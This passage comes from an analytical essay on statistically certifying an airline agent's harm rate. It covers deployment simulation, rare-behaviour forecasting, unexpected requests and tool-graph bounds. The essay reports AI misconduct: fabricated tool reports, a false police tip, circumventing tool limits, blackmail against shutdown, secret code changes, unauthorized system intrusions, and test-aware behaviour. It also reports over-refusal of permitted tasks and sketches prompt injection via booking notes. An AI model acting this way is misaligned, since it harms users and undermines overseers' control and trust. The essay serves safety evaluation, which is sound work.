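Replacing an agent's underlying model is a larger change than rewriting its instructions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of them rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Misreporting what a tool had returned rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 responses. Changes in what users asked may account for part of this, but an airline that switched models could not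 have assumed that its old results still applied.

### Very low harm rates

Suppose the airline sets its stricter bound for leaks at one in ten million tasks, or about one leak every eight years. It would need 30 million tests without a leak, equal to 25 years of its traffic.

Littlewood and Strigini analysed this problem for aircraft, whose critical systems had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They ask what an observer with no earlier knowledge should expect after software has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

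t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failure therefore has a 50% chance of lasting as long again. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer would first have to see that many, which would take about 114,000 years. Counting tasks instead of hours, an airline that has seen its agent complete 3,000 tests without harm has only a 3% chance (3,000/103,000) of getting through a month of 100,000 tasks without harm.

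An observer with strong earlier evidence can expect more, but that expectation then rests mostly on the earlier evidence. In one of their examples, an assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand has to believe the claim almost fully before the test begins. A developer's good record is of limited help. If a development method has succeeded on all of its last *n* products, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance of success on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 90% after eight successes.

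Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive over time. In test data from a command-and-control system, the average time between failures increased 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time increased nearly twelvefold. The most frequent faults appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them prevents fewer failures.

Readers have since credited the paper with setting a fixed limit, such as a failure rate of one in 10,000 or 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do. By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was then whether the test equipment and the program that checks each result could be trusted. The same applies to agents.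 An airline might be able to run a million conversations with simulated customers, but it would still have to show that these resembled real customers and that its grader detected the harm.

### Replaying real conversations

The developer of a new model can reduce the first of these doubts by replaying conversations that users had with the old one. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, call this deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent traffic, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next response. An automated audit searches the responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader, which is a language model with fixed instructions, counts the known kinds. The share of responses that contain misbehaviour is the forecast of the new model's rate after release. Once the model is released, the researchers apply the same grader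 to real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

They used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, held between August 2025 and March 2026. The 20 categories included disallowed content, such as harassment, and misaligned actions, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They took the conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

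OpenAI already had a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six errors from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, where the prompts had produced no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. Across all 27 comparable cases, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

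A certificate needs to state rates of harm as well as whether those rates rose or fell. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse, and involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it were searching. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match the previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

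Before seeing the results for GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat this assumption of no change. The data did not support it (*p* = 0.66). The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, partly because it badly underestimated how often the model would present invented facts as true. The simulation did better where the change was large, giving the closer forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but in only 3 of the other 9.

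A test of a second hypothesis, that the forecasts would be more accurate than estimates from the difficult prompts, gave a *p*-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results. They had also improved the simulation and revised some of their forecasts after the model's release, though before examining the traffic used to check the forecasts.

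To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users are the same, so any difference from its real behaviour must come from the simulated environment. They then compared this replay with one that used GPT-5.2's conversations, to isolate the effect of a different mix of conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They mainly suspect a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software that serves real users, and they have since fixed it.

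This is encouraging for an airline that replaces one model with another while its customers ask for much the same things. It does not help if the new agent can do something new, such as booking hotels, because customers will not have asked the old agent to do that. Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution" and warn against treating them as evidence of robustness to step changes in "model affordances", or what a model can do.

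An outside auditor may have no access to an airline's conversations, and public chats are a poor substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The results were informative about ordinary chat, but errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents.

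### Tests that the model recognises

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose an agent always asks for confirmation when a customer looks fictional but sometimes skips it with real ones. Then 3,000 tests without harm show only how it treats customers who look fictional. More tests of the same kind would tighten the bound on how often it causes harm, but the bound still wouldn't apply to real customers.

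Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 99–100% of records from conventional tests as tests, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. The researchers then looked for signs of awareness in the model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how others were overseeing it in 62–76% of cases in conventional tests for scheming or cheating, compared with 0.12% in real use.

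Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, but another model that read the reasoning judged that this awareness influenced decisions more often in the conventional tests than in the replays. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of comments in its reasoning is only weak evidence that it didn't notice. Because real people wrote the replayed conversations, they lack many of the clues that reveal a test, but an agent could still notice that the booking system behaves oddly.

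### Simulating the tools

A replayed agent needs tools that respond. If it used the live booking system, it could cancel real trips during the test, but if the tools gave unrealistic answers, it might behave differently than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues studied this problem with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, its coding agent. They used a second language model to simulate the tools. The model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

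To measure realism, they showed another model a real record and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the model mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the model did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding work with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were also similar to those in real use. That comparison used GPT-5.4 on both sides, so it tests the simulated tools but not a forecast for a new model.

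An airline may find this easier than OpenAI did, since a booking system has a limited set of operations and the airline can restore a copy from the right date. The conversations are harder to reproduce. Deployment simulation for ChatGPT regenerates only one response, after a conversation that the old model helped to write. A new agent might have asked different questions earlier and never reached that point, or it might cause harm three messages later. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but their experiments were preliminary. An airline whose agent must list the details, wait for the user to confirm and then act should still test whole tasks as well as single responses.

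### Forecasting rare behaviours

A test in which the agent causes no harm doesn't show how close it came to causing some. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, gets more information from each test by estimating the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. The paper calls this the elicitation probability, which corresponds to *h*(*g*), the harm rate for a single task. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

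The method turns each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. It assumes that among the highest scores, the share of queries above a given score, S(ψ), follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of *n* queries, the riskiest query should be near the level that only a fraction 1/*n* of queries exceed. Setting S to 1/*n* gives the score at that level, and the second formula turns it back into a probability:

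Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

p = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

Suppose the airline estimates *h*(*g*) for 1,000 tasks. The riskiest 1% have a harm rate of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1%, which is a single task, has a harm rate of 1%. For simplicity, we can draw the line through these two points. On that line, −log *p* falls by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of tasks. The predicted harm rate of the worst task is therefore 4.6% among 10,000 tasks and about 13% among 100,000, a month of the airline's traffic, compared with 1% for the worst task in the test.

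Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. It also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though these answers may not match what an agent does with real tools.

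A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a certificate. If the airline predicts a worst-task harm rate of 1%, the true figure could easily be 10%. The researchers also note that the forecast depends on only ten scores, so a different sample of queries could change it, and that the test may be too small to show how the extreme cases behave.

Estimating the probabilities for an agent also takes a lot of computation. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model's output probabilities. An agent can cancel the wrong booking after many different conversations, so the airline would have to run each task repeatedly and count how often the agent causes harm. If a task has a 0.1% harm rate, the airline would need about 1,000 runs to see one harm, and at that rate it would need a million runs to cover 1,000 tasks.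 The airline could reduce the number of runs by stopping early on tasks that look safe, since only the highest scores affect the forecast.

The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The researchers varied the number of queries but not their kind. They hope past queries will often represent future ones, but note that attackers adapt and that users find new applications as models improve.

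### Attempts that build on each other

A customer or an impostor who gets a refusal may try again. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what a record without failures implies about a long series of attempts. They study tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous multi-stage task, in which testers start the agent from a prepared state at each stage. The result depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails.

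Suppose an impostor must pass four checks to reach someone else's itinerary, and each attempt at a check has a 5% chance of success. If every failure sends the impostor back to the first check, the chance of passing all four within 100 attempts is at most 0.06%. If the agent remembers which checks the impostor has already passed, the chance is 74%. The airline can greatly reduce the risk by making the agent restart its identity checks after any failure.

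Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the same reasoning to test records. Suppose an agent fails all ten tests at each of four stages. We can then be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only 10 attempts if failures erase none.

Both figures depend on the "transport assumption" that the chance of success at each stage is no higher in real use than in the tests, whatever happened earlier. The tests do not check this assumption, and it could be false. For example, an impostor who has already obtained a customer's billing address may find every later check easier to pass than the testers did.

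### Using the forecasts in a certificate

Deployment simulation estimates an average over real traffic, so it can support the average claim. Suppose the airline replays 100,000 customer messages with a new agent and finds four harmful responses. The 95% upper bound is then about 9 per 100,000 responses. If each task takes five responses, this is 0.046% of tasks, less than half the limit. But that bound accounts only for sampling error. If the simulation underestimates the harm rate by a factor of 2.2, the true rate could reach the limit, and Williams and colleagues found that their forecasts were generally off by a factor of up to two to five. The airline would need a record of how far off its own forecasts had been before it could choose a safety margin.

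The simulation may also miss rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For a rare leak, the airline could use the method of Jones and colleagues, which is closer to the every-task claim because it predicts the harm rate of the worst task that customers are likely to bring. The prediction has no confidence level, so the airline could not put it in a certificate as a bound, but could use it to decide whether to launch. Either way, the airline should examine the ten riskiest tasks, since their risk may have a cause that it can fix.

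To certify the figure, the airline still needs fresh tasks drawn from its distribution, a grader it has checked, and a version of the agent that it will not change afterwards.

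## What happens when a user asks for something unexpected

Suppose the airline's agent passes its tests, and the airline certifies a harm rate of at most 0.1%. A tour leader then tells the agent, "Send my team every passenger's contact details." The tour leader only wants to warn fellow travellers that the coach to their hotel is late. Nothing in the airline's task distribution resembles this request, so no test included it.

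### A path that the tools always allowed

The agent's look-up tool opens a single booking when given a booking reference, but when given a flight number it returns the contact details of everyone on the flight. The developers built this bulk export for airport staff and left it switched on. The agent's message tool accepts any email address, because some customers want their itinerary sent to a work address.

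The graph below shows the states the agent can reach using these tools. The text before each arrow describes a tool call, and the text after it names the resulting state.

```
Start
├─ look up one booking → One booking open
│   ├─ message the customer → Customer answered
│   └─ change, cancel or refund → Booking changed
│       └─ message the customer → Customer answered
└─ export a passenger list → Whole list open
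    └─ message an outside address → List leaked (harmful state)
```

The expected tasks stay on the upper branch. The agent looks up a booking and replies when a user asks about flight status. It also changes the booking when a user wants to rebook, refund or cancel. No expected task needs a passenger list, so the agent could easily complete 3,000 clean tests without exporting one. The tour leader's request needs the two calls on the lower branch, one after the other.

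*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) models a tool-using agent with a graph in which tool calls are arrows between system states. What a call does depends on the call and the current state, and the user's request affects only which call the agent chooses. A new request therefore changes how likely the agent is to follow each arrow but leaves the arrows themselves unchanged.

The chance that a task *g* ends in this leak is

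P(leak | g) = P(export | g) × P(send outside | export, g)

For a flight status question, suppose the two chances are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Their product is 1 in 100 million, or about one leak in 80 years of the airline's traffic. For the tour leader's request, they might be 50% and 80%, which makes a leak 40% likely. The harmful state was reachable all along, but if nobody asks for the list during testing, an agent that would leak it gets the same clean results as one that would refuse.

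A developer can find the lower branch without running the agent. *GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) describes each tool by the facts it requires and the facts it produces, a notation the paper relates to classical planning software. The export requires a flight number and produces a passenger list, while the message tool requires some content and an address. The developer can then link each tool to any tool that requires what it produces, which reveals every path, including those that no expected task uses.

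Whether the agent has done something wrong depends on more than its path. If the duty manager asks the agent to send the list to the coach company, and the airline permits that, the same two calls are correct. The harm depends on who is asking, what that person is entitled to and where the message goes, and the agent may learn some of this only after it has started.

### The effect on the harm rate

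Let ε be the share of tasks that are unexpected and *N* their distribution. The harm rate over everything users ask is then

R = (1 − ε)R(D) + εR(N)

The airline has certified that R(D) is at most 0.1%. If 1% of tasks are unexpected and 20% of those end in harm, the expected tasks contribute up to 0.099% and the unexpected ones 0.2%. The bound triples to 0.3%, or about 300 harmful outcomes a month instead of 100. If the airline knows nothing about R(N), it has to allow for 100%, which raises the bound to 1.1%.

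| Share of unexpected tasks | Bound if 1% of them end in harm | If 20% do | If all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.30% | 1.1% |
| 3.3% | 0.13% | 0.76% | 3.4% |

The 1% is the estimate that the airline obtained earlier from its log, and the 3.3% is the upper limit. Both treat every unlogged kind of task as unexpected. The certified claim that R(D) is at most 0.1% remains true in every cell.

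The agent's assumed harm rate on expected tasks was 0.02%, well within its bound, which leaves the airline some margin for harm on unexpected tasks. With 1% of tasks unexpected, the overall rate stays below 0.1% as long as R(N) is below about 8%. If every unexpected task ended in harm, 80 of them a month would bring the overall rate to about 0.1%.

A more general limit covers any change in what users ask, including changes in the mix of familiar tasks. The total variation distance between the old distribution *D* and a new one *P* is the share of tasks that someone would have to replace to turn one into the other:

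TV(D, P) = ½ Σ |P(g) − D(g)|

Each replacement can at worst swap a task that never ends in harm for one that always does. The harm rate therefore cannot change by more than the distance:

|R(P) − R(D)| ≤ TV(D, P)

When a share ε of tasks comes from *N*, which has no tasks in common with *D*, the distance is exactly ε. Adding an ε of 1% to a bound of 0.1% again gives 1.1%.

This limit is very cautious when testers already know something about the tasks involved. The second airline, whose customers cancel more often, has 15% cancellations instead of 5% and 40% flight status questions instead of 50%. If the mix within each class is the same, the distance from the first airline is 10%, so the limit on the rise in the harm rate is ten percentage points, but the actual rise was only 0.02. The harm rates of the known classes run from 0.002% to 0.2%. Multiplying the 0.198-point gap between them by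 the 10% distance gives a much tighter limit of about 0.02 percentage points. For unexpected tasks, nobody has measured the highest harm rate, so the airline has to use 100%.

### Why old tests cannot be reweighted

When the mix of familiar tasks changes, the airline can reuse its test results by weighting each one by P(g)/D(g), which statisticians call importance weighting. To apply the first airline's results to the second, each cancellation test counts three times (15% divided by 5%) and each flight status test 0.8 times.

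For the tour leader's request, D(g) is zero, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. The software that calculates the average won't report an error, because no test contains the request and it never attempts the division. If 1% of tasks are now unexpected, each old test gets a weight of 0.99, and the estimated harm rate falls from 0.02% to 0.0198%. But if 20% of the unexpected tasks end in harm, the true rate has risen to 0.22%.

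Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a test of whether a model did the right thing "given a specific input". Reweighting changes how much each input counts, but it cannot add an input that nobody tried. Running more tests from the old distribution doesn't help either.

A task that was very rare in testing causes almost as much trouble as one that never appeared. Suppose a request made up 1 in 100,000 tasks during testing and now makes up 1 in 100. Reweighting then counts each test of that request 1,000 times. A random sample of 3,000 tests has a 97% chance of not containing the request, in which case reweighting misses it. If the sample contains it once and that test ends in harm, the single result adds 33 percentage points to the estimated harm rate.

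The airline can't draw conclusions about unexpected tasks unless it tests them or makes an assumption that connects them to the tasks it has tested. For example, it might assume that the agent guards a list of 180 passengers as carefully as one passenger's details. That could well be true, but the airline's own tests provide no direct evidence for it.

### Where unexpected tasks come from

Most unexpected tasks are probably like the tour leader's, ordinary needs that the developers did not think of. Someone loses a passport an hour before boarding, or a storm strands a school orchestra with forty instruments. These needs come in bursts, so ε could be close to zero in a quiet month and several percent during a strike. Familiar use also shifts from week to week. In ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than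 they changed when the next model arrived, although OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during that time. The researchers now suspect that recent conversations predict behaviour better than a long history does, which helps with gradual drift but not with a sudden burst of unexpected requests.

Some requests look familiar but leave the goal unclear. "Sort out my Thursday flight" could mean checking it, moving it or cancelling it. Suresh Babu and Shukla use the term wrong-goal execution for a failure in which every tool call makes sense for a goal the user did not have. They tested seven models on 120 tasks, some of them deliberately vague. When the software around the agent always accepted the most likely reading of a request, the agent pursued the wrong goal 19.4% of the time. Their method compares the most likely reading with the runner-up, and asks the user to clarify if the two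 are about equally likely or if the top reading is doubtful. It can also require more certainty before the agent sends, deletes or shares anything. With this method, wrong goals fell to 2.5% and task success rose from 80.1% to 97.0%. Real customers may be vague less often than the test requests were, so an airline should not expect the same rates.

A harmful path can also be spread over several harmless tasks. Suppose one traveller in a group asks the agent to replace the contact address on the booking with their own, which discloses nothing. The next day, the traveller asks for the full itinerary, and the agent sends it to the address on file, as it should. The traveller now has everyone else's details. The airline restored its copy of the booking system after every test, so no test could have included both steps. The airline also counts harm separately for each task, so both tasks would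 have passed.

R(N) is an average, but users who search for failures choose their tasks with the results in mind, looking for the worst case and repeating it. If a wording causes a failure on 1% of attempts, someone who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of causing at least one. If they post the wording online, ε also rises.

Other agents may soon give the airline's agent many of its tasks. A travel-planning agent that sends 2,000 requests overnight accounts for 2% of the airline's monthly traffic. If those requests all follow one template that contains an unexpected task, the airline's agent receives that task 2,000 times before staff arrive in the morning.

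Lastly, a better agent attracts new requests, such as the group bookings that customers had given up asking the old chatbot to make. This makes the airline's old records less useful for predicting what users will ask.

Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which a third party hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a booking note that tells it to forward the passenger list. The customer may have asked only for a summary of the notes, which is an expected task, so an airline that refused every unexpected task would still be exposed to the attack. The attack raises *h*(*g*) for the expected task and so increases R(D), but it doesn't change ε.

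### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An agent can find a harmful way to act that its instructions didn't rule out, as Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows. It lists four kinds of action that Claude models took during tests and internal work. The models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own tools, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites.

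One of those forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal data, but they did not forbid the model to submit forms in general. On 18 July, the model landed on a page about an unsolved homicide that included a form for tips but no description of a suspect. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and submitted the form without a name or contact details.

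The police department's system flagged Claude's fake murder tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, none of which the department processed.

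Nobody at Anthropic asked for a witness statement. The assignment had the model write its own goal for whatever page came up, so its task could involve anything on the web. In the graph, the rules removed five dangerous arrows but left a sixth. Banning forms would have removed that one too, but web pages also use forms for search boxes and newsletter settings, and a model that could not use them would struggle with many harmless tasks.

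According to *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic concluded that some of these failures might not have happened if the tasks had stated what was in and out of scope. The company also acknowledged that Claude encounters ambiguous and impossible tasks every day in real use, and several of its cases came from regular work rather than tests.

This incident isn't enough to calculate R(N), because the rate depends on how many random pages Haiku 4.5 visited as well as how many went wrong. The missing rule also doesn't fully explain the incident. A new employee with the same instructions would know not to invent a sighting for the police, and an agent with the same understanding would not need a rule for every form on the web.

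### Telling risky requests from forbidden ones

AgentBoundary, the set of tests built by Yang and colleagues, directly tests this kind of understanding. Most tests compare harmful requests with harmless ones that differ in many other ways, such as the tools they need. If an agent fails a harmless task, the tester can't easily tell whether it was too cautious or not capable enough. Yang and colleagues instead write four versions of the same job, which share a topic, a set of tools and a similar sequence of steps but differ in whether the request looks risky and whether the agent is allowed to carry it out. The airline examples in this table are invented.

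| | The agent may do it | The agent may not do it |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | "Email me my itinerary" | "Send my team every passenger's contact details" |
| Looks risky | A tour operator with permission asks for the contact details of all forty clients on its own booking | "Copy the passenger list so I can sell it" |

A language model writes the versions in a fixed order. It starts from an openly harmful task, disguises the intent while keeping the forbidden action, writes a plainly lawful task that uses the same tools, and then combines the disguise with the lawful setting. A second check sends faulty versions back for revision. The agent being tested sees the request, the tools and their responses, but not which version it has. Automatic judges read everything the agent did, along with the final state of the simulated system, and score its helpfulness and the safety of its tool calls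 from 0 to 3, where 2 or more is a pass. Human reviewers came within one point of the judges in 91.0% of comparisons on helpfulness and 96.7% on safety.

The researchers ran 17 combinations of model and surrounding software on 1,000 families of four tasks. The table gives results for six of these combinations on the two versions in each family whose appearance is misleading.

| Model | Completed permitted tasks that look risky | Stayed safe on forbidden tasks that look routine |
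|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The best models almost never carried out the disguised harmful task, but they also failed most of the permitted tasks that looked like it. In 16 of the 17 combinations, the most common failure within a matched pair was to handle the forbidden version safely and fail the permitted one. Much of the agents' safety seems to come from general caution about requests that sound dangerous. Since a refusal isn't a harmful state, such an agent would rate highly on a certificate that counts only harm, even though users with a good reason for their request, like the tour operator, would have to phone instead.

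Safety and completion of permitted tasks don't trade off at a fixed rate. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many permitted tasks. Completion also depends on the software that runs the model. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of permitted tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 36.6% in OpenClaw, which pushes a model to keep using its tools until it finishes. Yang and colleagues also trained a small add-on that revises the agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent has learned so far. Across ten combinations, it raised completion of permitted tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on forbidden ones by 5.4. Some of the agents' mistakes therefore came from failing to properly use evidence they had already seen.

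### Whether caution carries over

A defender of the certificate could say that the worry about unexpected tasks is excessive. Developers train a model to consider consequences rather than training it on a list of approved requests, so a model that protects one passenger's phone number should protect 180 of them without separate instructions. An odd request might even make the model more careful. If so, R(N) could be close to R(D), or below it, and a few unexpected tasks would hardly matter.

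Evidence supports this view. AgentBoundary's disguised tasks resemble the tour leader's request fairly well, and the better models passed nearly all of them. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests with how they behaved in real use when they met similar warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did better in real use, which suggests that safety tests can make an agent look worse than it is.

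Their follow-up experiment makes the result less reassuring for unfamiliar tasks. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its performance substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose made its performance substantially worse. The models that most often misread a test's purpose also tended to show the largest gaps. A model's caution thus depended on how well it understood the situation, and a model may easily misunderstand an unexpected task. Hsu and Arnesen also matched real decisions to similar ones in the tests, so they did not test new kinds of decisions.

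Training methods seem to affect how well good behaviour carries over to situations a model wasn't trained on. After Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs of one simulated scenario, Anthropic's researchers found that training on similar prompts did not improve the model's alignment more generally. Teaching the principles behind good behaviour could work better, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score*.

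Claude Haiku 4.5, the model with the perfect score, also sent the false tip. The score concerned deliberate misconduct in dramatic situations, such as blackmail to avoid a shutdown, whereas the tip looks more like carelessness on a dull assignment. Anthropic itself did not trust the test results to represent real extreme situations. The model often remarked that it was being tested, and its system card, the safety test report that Willison quotes, describes a suite with many similar variants of three core scenarios.

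Researchers also keep finding new failures when they test new scenarios. A year after reporting the blackmail, Anthropic described four more kinds of misconduct by leading models in simulated work. Agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later, and coached people to disclose confidential information. The researchers were looking for failures, so these cases show that some tasks lead to misconduct, but not how often users would give agents those tasks.

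During cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a partner's mistake had given it to them. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic at first thought the models had taken the targets for part of the exercise. It later concluded that they had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real, and it wrote, "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us." The models were doing a familiar task under unfamiliar conditions. When Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, it found the four incidents it already knew about. That rate is tiny, but the great majority of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so it gives little idea of how often a model would misbehave when it had the chance.

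Newer models do seem to be improving. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainers. Brinsa reports that when Anthropic replayed that situation, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and newer Claude models between zero and 13% of the time. Anthropic doubts that the newer models held back because they recognised a test. The institute, which also replayed the situation and has seen those models mention being tested far more often, thinks the cause is unclear. Even a real improvement might not extend to other kinds of requests, because both organisations were replaying a known attack.

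The evidence is strong enough to influence which model the airline buys. Suppose the airline uses the AgentBoundary failure rates as guesses at R(N), and assumes that 1% of tasks are unexpected and that R(D) is at its limit of 0.1%. Claude Opus 4.8's failure rate of 0.1% would leave the overall harm rate at 0.1%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's 17.8% would raise it to 0.28%. These results are still guesses, because Yang and colleagues built their forbidden tasks by disguising kinds of misuse that had already been listed, and the list might not have included an invented witness statement on a police website.

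## Bounding harm whatever the user asks

The airline's agent acts only through tools that the airline provides, so the airline can list everything the agent can do, even though it can't list everything customers might ask. The airline could therefore limit the harm that any sequence of tool calls can cause, instead of trying to predict requests. It would put an action filter between the agent and its tools to block certain calls, and then calculate the worst outcome that the remaining calls allow.

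Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, turn this idea into a certificate that limits the chance of irreversible harm during one task, whichever language model is used behind the filter. Control engineers distinguish a controller, which chooses actions, from the system that responds to them. Here the language model is the controller, and the tools, databases and users are the system. Baheri and Wei analyse the system because a language model is too opaque to analyse directly and developers replace it every few months.

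### Reducing a conversation to a few facts

Conversations vary endlessly, so the method summarises each one with a few yes-or-no facts that an engineer chooses. To guard against leaks, the airline might record whether the agent has read other passengers' details, whether it has sent a message since then, and whether it has stopped. That gives four states:

- Clean: the agent has seen only the customer's own booking.
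- Exposed: the agent has read other passengers' details.
- Leaked: the agent has sent a message after reading them. This is the harmful state.
- Halted: the agent has handed the conversation to staff.

The agent can make four kinds of call: looking up a booking, exporting a passenger list, sending a message and halting. The airline counts every message from an exposed agent as a leak, even though some would give nothing away, because telling which ones would take judgement.

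Baheri and Wei assume that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current facts and the next call. The rest of the conversation can influence which call the agent chooses, but not what the call does. They also assume that tools respond the same way whichever model calls them, and that the agent can always halt safely. Finally, they treat harmful states as "absorbing", which means that nothing the agent does later can undo the harm, such as leaking a passport number.

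### The worst that any agent could do

Let Vₖ(s) be the highest chance that any agent has of reaching a harmful state from state *s* with *k* calls left. With no calls left, this is 1 in the harmful state and 0 everywhere else. Each further call follows from the one before:

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted calls *a* of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that call *a* moves the system from *s* to *s′*. The sum is the chance of eventual harm after that call, and the maximum picks the most dangerous call the filter permits. The value stays at 1 in Leaked and 0 in Halted.

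Suppose that exporting a list always exposes the agent. Looking up a booking usually leaves it clean, but 1% of the time a fault in the tool returns the whole passenger list. Suppose also that the filter permits everything. A clean agent cannot cause a leak with one call, so V₁(Clean) = 0. An exposed agent can cause one by sending a message, so V₁(Exposed) = 1. With two calls, the worst agent exports the list and sends it, so V₂(Clean) = 1. The tour leader's request leads to these same two calls.

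Now suppose the filter blocks exports. The worst agent keeps looking up bookings until the tool malfunctions, and then sends what it has received:

V₂(Clean) = 0.99 × V₁(Clean) + 0.01 × V₁(Exposed) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

V₃(Clean) = 0.99 × V₂(Clean) + 0.01 × V₂(Exposed) = 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199

The airline could instead permit exports but block every message from an exposed agent. The table compares the worst-case chance of a leak for an agent that starts clean.

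| Calls left | Everything permitted | Exports blocked | Messages blocked once exposed |
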